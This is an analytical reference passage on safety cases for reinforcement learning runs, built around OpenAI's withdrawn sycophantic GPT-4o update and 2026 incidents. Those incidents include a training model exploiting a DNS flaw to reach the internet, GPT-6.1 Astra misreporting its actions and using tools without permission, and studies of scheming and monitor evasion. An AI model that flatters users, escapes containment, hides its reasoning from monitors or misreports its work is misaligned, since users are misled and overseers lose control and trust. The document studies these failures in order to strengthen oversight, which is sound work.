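Random testing also helps because it doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of a failure. An expert who reads 30,000 replies may notice the glass-cleaner advice without having considered distribution shift. But somebody still has to recognise the harm, and monitoring after release has the same limitation. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers often propose monitoring for unforeseen dangers, then have to accept a residual doubt about whether the monitor would recognise them. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system can withstand a failure nobody foresaw.

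For a learned reward, the best-of-n bound comes closest to resilience because it also covers kinds of harm that no challenger has thought of. A developer who instead relies on a KL budget depends much more on having a complete list of defeaters.

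## A worked example: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

The weak points in an invented case like the cleaning assistant are easy to find because the same author wrote the case and its flaws. A real update that went wrong, and whose developer explained why, is a fairer test. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become too sycophantic.

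### What OpenAI changed, tested and missed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave far more detail. Willison (2025), who had found the first post thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. The reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave). The weight on each signal affects how the final model behaves.

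The April update changed how training used user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither post identifies that primary signal or says how the signals were weighted. The posts differ slightly on the ratings, which the first describes as a normal part of training and the second as an addition in this update.

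A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.2. With one change, flattery is still 0.3 points behind, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution to the training problem cuts its odds to 5% of the reference policy's. With all three, flattery is 0.1 points ahead and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. (These figures are invented, and memory and fresher data would affect the reward less directly.)

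Before release, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, and also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI tracked hallucination and deception too, but mainly to follow progress and not to block a launch.
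- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The results were favourable.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said that it felt slightly off.

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process.

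Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding.

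OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described subtle changes that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

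### The argument OpenAI could have written

The tree below is this reference's reconstruction of an argument for the update. OpenAI's posts contain no assurance case. C0 normally covers a training run, but the decision here was whether to launch the update, so C0's last clause now includes withholding or withdrawing it.

```
C0: Training GPT-4o against the new mix of reward signals, with the
    planned optimiser and budget, on ChatGPT conversations, keeps harmful
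    sycophancy below a stated rate, and OpenAI withholds or withdraws the
    update if it does not.
    Context: the Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy
    Argument (decomposition)
        Side claim (combination): Changes that look beneficial separately
                    remain beneficial together.
            Evidence: separate tests of each change
        Side claim (other harms): The update causes no other serious harm.
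            Evidence: safety evaluations
        C1 (sound judgements): The people whose ratings feed the reward
            prefer replies that serve them to replies that only please.
            Evidence: A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.
        C2 (accuracy on tested data): The combined reward reproduces sound
            judgements on conversations kept out of training.
            Evidence: none reported
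        C3 (accuracy that carries over): The combined reward stays
            accurate on the replies that the updated model writes.
            Evidence: offline evaluations of the updated model
            Evidence: A/B tests
            Defeater (rebutting): Some expert testers say that the updated
                model feels off.
        C4 (limited optimisation): The optimiser and budget keep the model
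            from favouring flattery that the reward overrates.
            Evidence: none reported, apart from earlier GPT-4o updates
        C5 (valid evidence, timely warning): The tests would expose
            sycophancy, and monitoring would reveal it in time.
            Evidence: a plan to watch early usage and user feedback
```

The gaps under C2 and C4 may reflect what OpenAI chose to publish, since a company would normally record reward accuracy and the settings of a run. The missing rate in C0 is probably a real gap, because without a test for sycophancy OpenAI could not have measured whether the model stayed below any limit.

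Most of the evidence is under C3 because it concerns replies from the finished model. Those replies are the right thing to test, and a developer who tested them well enough could tolerate some ignorance about the reward. But none of the formal tests measured the behaviour that C0 is about, and the only evidence reported before release that came close was the testers' unease.

### The defeaters

The defeaters and their classification are also this reference's own.

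| Defeater | Attacks | Type | Who could have raised it before release | Discharged before release? | What would have discharged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users reward replies that flatter them | C1 | Rebutting | Anyone who knew the research on training with user feedback | No | Experts judge replies with a thumbs-up, without seeing the ratings, and find no excess of flattery |
| 2. The offline evaluations do not measure sycophancy | Step from the evaluations to C3 | Undercutting | Anyone who compared the evaluations with the Model Spec | No | A sycophancy test that the new model passes and a known sycophantic model fails |
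| 3. The A/B test counts the same kind of approval as the new reward | A/B results under C3 | Undermining | The analysts who ran the test | No | Experts read a sample of the A/B conversations and judge them independently |
| 4. The model feels off to expert testers | C3 | Rebutting | The testers, who did raise it | No, managers overruled it | An explanation of what felt off, and a count showing that it was rare or harmless |
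| 5. Separate tests do not show how the changes interact | Side claim (combination) | Undercutting | The engineers who combined them | No | Versions with each change removed in turn, compared for sycophancy |
| 6. Short tests miss effects that build up over weeks | Step from the A/B test to C3 | Undercutting | Researchers who had studied heavy users | No | A longer trial that measures how users fare as well as what they like |
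| 7. A full rollout exposes everyone before monitoring reveals the problem | C5 | Rebutting | The staff who planned the rollout | No | A staged release with a sycophancy measure that halts it |
| 8. The version kept for a rollback is also sycophantic | Last clause of C0 | Rebutting | Possibly staff who had seen strange messages from users in March | No | The same sycophancy test on the March version |

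Defeater 7 was less serious than it might have been, because the flattery was so obvious that users noticed it within hours. A subtler change could have lasted for months. Defeater 8 did hold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reverted to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic.

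### How favourable averages outweighed the testers

OpenAI says it weighed good evaluations and A/B results against the subjective impressions of some testers, and launched because the users who tried the model liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the chosen version also made users more likely to come back daily, a measure the product team followed closely.

The A/B results gave almost no reassurance about sycophancy. Suppose, using invented percentages throughout, that 60% of sound updates would win such a test, and 80% of sycophantic ones would, because people enjoy praise. The measure of evidential weight from Assurance 2.0 then gives winning a weight of (0.6 − 0.8) / (0.6 + 0.8), or about −0.14, so a win counts slightly against the claim that the update is sound. If testers feel that something is off in 20% of sound updates and 60% of sycophantic ones, their unease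 has a weight of −0.5. Like extra labels from the same raters, a larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

Defeater 3 makes this worse because the new reward came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also reported such ratings among its results. A model trained to earn approval then earned it, which shows that the training worked as designed but gives little evidence about whether approval was a good target. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply, as when a user rates their own conversation.

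The A/B test could also miss rare harms. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a harm that reached one user in 100,000 each week would affect 5,000 of them. A week-long test with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no cases of that harm. Even if it included one, the affected user might have given the reply a thumbs-up.

### Which defeaters a careful team would have listed

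OpenAI could have raised defeaters 1 and 2 from what was already known. Before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In its August 2024 release notes, while announcing an update that users tended to prefer, it had also admitted that measuring changes in behaviour in fine detail was still a research problem.

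Defeater 3 takes slightly more thought, but a reviewer would find it by asking where the test labels come from. Nobody had to search for defeater 4.

The fifth is harder to judge. Any engineer knows that separately tested changes can interact, so a careful team would have listed that general doubt. But OpenAI may have learned only after the failure that its primary signal had been restraining flattery and that the new signals had diluted it.

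Defeater 6 was partly foreseeable. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation was a reason to look beyond short-term approval, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm. But in April, a team could only have guessed that memory would be a major cause. OpenAI says memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

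The eighth looks obvious mainly in hindsight. In March, company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, but the emails did not show which version was responsible. A team about to replace the March version would have had little reason to audit it unless the team was already running a sycophancy test and wanted a comparison.

This exercise starts from a known failure and looks back for warnings, which makes them easier to find. In early April, a team might have listed fifty worries, including needless refusals, political bias and overlong answers, most of which would never have materialised. It would still have had good reason to put sycophancy near the top, because the update added a direct reward for pleasing users and a basic test for it needed few resources compared with a training run.

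### Would the notation have changed the decision?

A GSN diagram could have included every favourable result and left out what the testers reported. In Assurance 2.0, the writer would have needed a side claim such as "Replies that users like in a short test are good for them", and evidence for it. In eliminative argumentation, a writer who tried to use the A/B results to rebut the defeater "Unless the update makes the model sycophantic" would probably have seen that the results didn't address it.

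The clearest benefit would therefore have come weeks before the launch meeting, when there was still time to build the missing test. Building it might have been enough, depending on what it measured. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. A test built on that definition could catch a model that agrees with a wrong date but miss one that encourages someone to act on an angry impulse, which is one of the behaviours OpenAI reported. Passing such a narrow test would have made the case for launching look stronger.

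Without a test result, the notation could only have been used to record the disagreement. The people who approved the launch knew that some testers were uneasy and decided to go ahead. They could have marked defeater 4 as residual, written that user approval justified the risk, and still launched on the same day. The Decoder reported that Altman was already conceding during the rollout that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (flatters too heavily) and promising a fix. OpenAI evidently did not consider some degree of flattery a reason to hold the release.

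The decision lacked a rule about open defeaters. Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, C0 would have been unsupported until somebody gave reasons for dismissing or accepting the testers' doubt. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz proposes a stricter rule that would give the expert testers a veto, so the company would have to find out why a model felt wrong and persuade them before launching. The obvious drawback is false alarms. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, so if testers objected to 20% of sound updates, a veto would cause about one needless delay a year. That seems acceptable for a product with 500 million weekly users, although testers could gradually learn to stop objecting under commercial pressure.

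### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Many of the process changes OpenAI announced correspond to the defeaters above. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, which addresses defeater 2, and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. This is close to the missing rule for defeater 4. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release, improve its checks against the Model Spec, and explain known limitations in release notes.

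In the first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects, which is relevant to defeater 6. It did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Mowshowitz considers this the main omission because he thinks such ratings should be used only to assess a model. In the same article, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe calls training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Defeater 1 therefore remained open, although a good sycophancy test might reveal its effects before release.

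Some evidence suggests that monitoring could trigger a quick withdrawal. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected more content flags. That supports the second half of C5 for harms that such tools recognise, but they are unlikely to flag flattery.

GPT-4o remained difficult to manage even after OpenAI withdrew the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers, and that officials found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, officially because its use was declining.

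## Safety cases for reinforcement learning runs at AI laboratories

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its managers did not have to answer the testers' doubts. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including reinforcement learning experiments. The requirement followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Much of it covers what a model might do during training, and it deals less fully with whether the reward is right.

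### What OpenAI asks of a training run

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI described what a safety case for a training run should contain in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's list of its safety research, *Safety Systems*, calls the document "initial guidelines". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Other documents cover deployment, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models released outside the company and to some used inside it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

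Several of the guidelines concern the reward. People and AI agents review the training data, and developers study earlier runs and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Graders must not see the policy's reasoning, a rule OpenAI had accidentally broken in the runs that Redwood Research reviewed. Developers also test the policy's alignment, track whether it recognises the tests, and set blocking thresholds, which are results that stop a run from going ahead.

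Other guidelines are precautions in case the policy misbehaves anyway. Developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. A monitor watches for misaligned actions, alerts an on-call staff member and can pause the run automatically.

The rest are about decisions. Staff hold pre-mortems and record dissents, senior leaders approve the run, and the case lists the residual risks. Developers must be able to pause a run or roll it back. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that they should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade other models. Tracing is especially useful for a learned reward because, if a misaligned model turns out to have graded another run, C1 (sound judgements)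 and C2 (accuracy on tested data) lose their support in that run too.

The mapping below is original to this report and relies on summaries by The Indian Express, IT之家 and Zvi Mowshowitz, who notes in thezvi that the full guidelines expand on many of these points.

| Supporting claim | Guidelines that bear on it | Defeater without a named answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1: sound judgements | Dataset review by people and AI agents | The judges cannot see the harm, cannot recognise it, or prefer it |
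| C2: accuracy on tested data | Grader tuning, study of earlier runs | Good average accuracy hides errors on one kind of request |
| C3: accuracy that carries over | Alignment tests of the policy | The reward model overrates replies that the policy learns after the last test |
| C4: limited optimisation | Blocking thresholds, pausing | A more capable policy finds errors that earlier ones missed |
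| C5: valid evidence, timely warning | Graders kept from reasoning, tracking of evaluation awareness, monitoring | Reward hacking spreads to tasks that nobody tested |

The guidelines support C5 most and C3 and C4 least. An alignment test can show that a policy has gone wrong, but a pass gives little evidence about the replies the policy will learn to write over the next thousand steps. The summaries also don't mention a limit on optimisation, such as a KL budget, or a check of the reward model on fresh replies. OpenAI did report in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. This is the right kind of work for C3, but to use it in a safety case, OpenAI would have to report how often the improved reward models misjudge what the current policy writes.

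Containment limits the damage a policy can do during training, which matters far more for an agent with strong hacking skills than for the cleaning assistant. It doesn't support any of the five claims, because it works whether or not the reward is accurate. A developer could therefore have an excellent case for running the training without having any case for using the resulting model.

### The pauses of 2026

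OpenAI had stopped work several times before it published the guidelines. In July it disclosed that it had taken an internal model offline to build new safeguards. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller ones. Starting small is a sensible way to gather evidence for C4, but small runs can mislead, as when the behaviour of Pan and colleagues' agents changed abruptly as their networks grew.

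The September pause tested the stopping rule. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address book, and gained limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. There was confusion over whether it should stop, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

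OpenAI already had a rule that might have ended the run sooner. Under the August standard, staff who received a highest-priority alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The new guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody acknowledged the alert. A safer default would be to pause the run unless a named person records a reason to continue.

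In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that every research job must consult before a model produces more output. A job can continue for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. These are improvements, but most of the delay occurs before anyone gives the order. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and staff could take another 30 to assess it, so the 35 seconds would add only about 1% to the delay.

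OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. It had first had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This careful claim is much weaker than saying that no such route exists.

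The repairs in these reports all concern containment and monitoring. They are a good response to the concern that a model might escape again, but they give no reason to think the reward behind the September model had improved by October. The case for restarting also does not specify when it should be revised. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI plans to restore broader access once its safeguards justify it, but does not explain which improvements would be enough.

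### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model unconnected with the September escape. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

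This looks like the decision that OpenAI failed to make about GPT-4o. This time the company tested for the relevant behaviour, got bad results and withheld the model. But comparison with the previous version is a weak standard, and C0 requires the absolute rate. If GPT-6 Astra misreported its actions in a hypothetical 2% of tasks, a successor at 1.9% would pass, and so would one at 1.8% after that, even if the tolerable rate were 0.1%.

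OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Whether that is wise depends on why the model regressed. If the reward favoured reports that left out failed steps, another run against the same reward would probably teach the same habit. The guidelines call for a root-cause investigation of misalignment incidents, and an assurance case for the next run should start with the findings of that investigation. The omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports suggest that the problem is hard to fix.

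### Who writes the case, attacks it and stops the run

Under the guidelines, the leaders who run the training, such as the head of a research department or a vice-president of research, are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Their performance reviews should reflect both. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then each have a veto.

Accountability gives research leaders a strong reason to take the case seriously. But a leader whose pay depends on having few incidents also has a reason to classify a borderline event as less serious. The research lead both defends the case and helps approve it, so only two of the three vetoes belong to people without direct responsibility for the run. Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power to stop a run doesn't lie with one level of management.

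Part of the argument against the safety case comes from the recorded dissents. According to OpenAI's November account of its risk management, the company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions but is not required to, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, so the group has less power than any one of the three executives.

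None of these arrangements requires anyone to try to argue that the run is *unsafe*, the way the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. A pre-mortem comes closest. For a dissent to work as a defeater, the case must remain unapproved until the leader who overrules the dissent has recorded an answer to it. Otherwise the dissent can simply be set aside, as OpenAI set aside its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

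### The outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

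Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has the task closest to the subject of learned rewards. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims:

- Training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attacks do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
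- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about training is narrower than C0, since a reward can overrate bad cleaning advice without favouring subversion. It could mean either that no subversive episode earned a high reward during the run, or that the reward would not have favoured subversion if the policy had tried it. Apollo could investigate the first using the training records. To test the second, it would need to produce subversive behaviour deliberately and see how the graders score it, much as the imagined developer does in Anthropic's "Incentives Analysis" sketch. The second, stronger claim matters more for the next model, which may try things this one never did.

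Even the weaker version is hard to check by sampling, because a random sample of training episodes could easily miss rare subversion. Apollo will therefore depend heavily on its access to the behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged. But this helps only if the monitors detect subversion, which is the last of the four claims. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If the report on incentives comes out first, its conclusion will depend on the assumption that the monitors detect subversion, which Apollo will not yet have tested.

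*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming. The model's rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

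Among the other assessors, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will see documentation from OpenAI's safety cases. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

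The assessors have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. METR's task is also narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed.

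The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Outside readers will therefore at least see where some of the gaps are. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

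OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The critics include three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, welcomes the work but notes that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Every OpenAI safety case depends on staff doing what the document describes, but nobody outside the company checks that they do, and the delayed shutdown in September shows why somebody should.

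### What other organisations do

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to *develop*, which in their usage includes training and fine-tuning. Two years later, most comparable commitments are still less specific about training runs than OpenAI's guidelines.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares three companies' policies as of that year. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk decisions went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside normal management. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review the response. DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers a finished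 model, not a training run.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says was independent of any safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the delay and says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this.

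On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and should check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on the safety-case argument itself. The approach Pfau described for its alignment team addresses the doubt about C3 more directly than any of the company policies, but the debate sketch shows that it is far from practical use.

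### Events that should reopen the case

A safety case for a training run goes out of date faster than one for a chemical works, because the run is meant to change the system that the case describes. Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a method from the self-driving car industry. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in the case and writes the argument in a form that software can check. When an indicator crosses its threshold or someone changes the system, the software identifies the claims that need review. They demonstrate the method on a case about offensive cyber capabilities, and stress that it can't correct an argument that was wrong from the start.

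The same method could work for a learned reward. The events below are this reference's own suggestions.

| Event | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| An audit finds a kind of harm that the judges miss | C1 |
| The developer retrains or replaces the reward model | C2, C3 |
| Experts reject replies that the reward model scores highly | C3 |
| The policy passes a capability test that it used to fail | C4 |
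| A grader turns out to have seen the policy's reasoning | C5 |
| The policy mentions being under test much more often | C5, and any claim that relies on those tests |
| A monitor goes down or a shutdown takes too long | C5 |

A poorly chosen indicator can miss capability gains that should reopen a safety case. For its proposed capability limits, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces many of its gains that way, so developers who reopened a case only when perplexity improved could overlook an increase in capability that makes the old evidence for C4 obsolete.

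Control Room could help enforce such a system. It already links each agentic job to an approved safety case and checks the job's authorisation whenever the model needs to produce output. OpenAI could withdraw that authorisation when an indicator shows that the case no longer holds. At present, the reported trigger is a monitor that detects a possible problem. A job could therefore still be running in week six on an approval that was sound in week one, even though the reward model had since changed.

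### Is a list of safeguards an argument?

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would put the field far ahead of where it was, but that a developer could follow all of them and still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists risks and a safeguard for each. Such a list lacks the argument that a safety case needs.

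The missing argument matters when safeguards can fail together. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But suppose 5% of dangerous actions are of a kind that no layer can detect, for example because all three layers rely on the policy's reasoning and the policy hides it. Each layer could still miss 10% overall, but about 5% of dangerous actions would get past all three, fifty times as many. The list of safeguards is the same in both scenarios, so an Assurance 2.0 case would need a side claim that the layers fail independently, and evidence for it.

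A defender of the guidelines could answer that a list of safeguards is the starting point for a safety case. Reviewers can also add the missing inferences to the record of dissents and residual risks, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes plans to make attacks by AI auditors a core source of evidence for its cases. This answer is fair if the internal cases connect each safeguard to a claim. Transluce will see some of the documentation and might be able to check whether they do.

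Letting the list grow one incident at a time is risky. Mowshowitz made this complaint in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, his article on the internal model that OpenAI took offline. He argues that a developer who uses each incident to find the underlying problem can make progress, while one who keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". For instance, if a policy escapes through DNS, fixing the DNS settings removes one route, but the defeater about the reward remains until someone finds out why the policy tried to escape.

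### Is there time to write one?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a more pessimistic objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). A high-assurance case would show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. He argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't know how to write such a case in time and won't pause long enough to learn how.

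At the pace of model development in 2026, a reviewer would still be reading the safety case for one model when the next was ready. Anthropic estimated in its 2024 sketches that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, and outsiders needed three months for one round of objections to DeepMind's. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. Outside investigators are also short of time. Those who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

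However, companies have been more willing to pause than a sceptic might have expected. OpenAI interrupted its training twice between July and October and gave up a release, which weakened its competitive position somewhat. One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, long enough to repair sandboxes but not to establish C3. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind, and longer pauses may well depend on such standards.

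Developers can also save time by reusing parts of a case. A test of the judges against known answers may serve several runs on the same tasks, if somebody repeats it on the new policy's replies. Developers can also make a weaker claim. A developer who can't show that a reward model will withstand a month of reinforcement learning may be able to show that it can safely choose the best of 16 replies, because that argument requires only a measurement of the reference policy. The short case should then state the limit on optimisation as a condition of approval, and a run that exceeds it should lose its authorisation.
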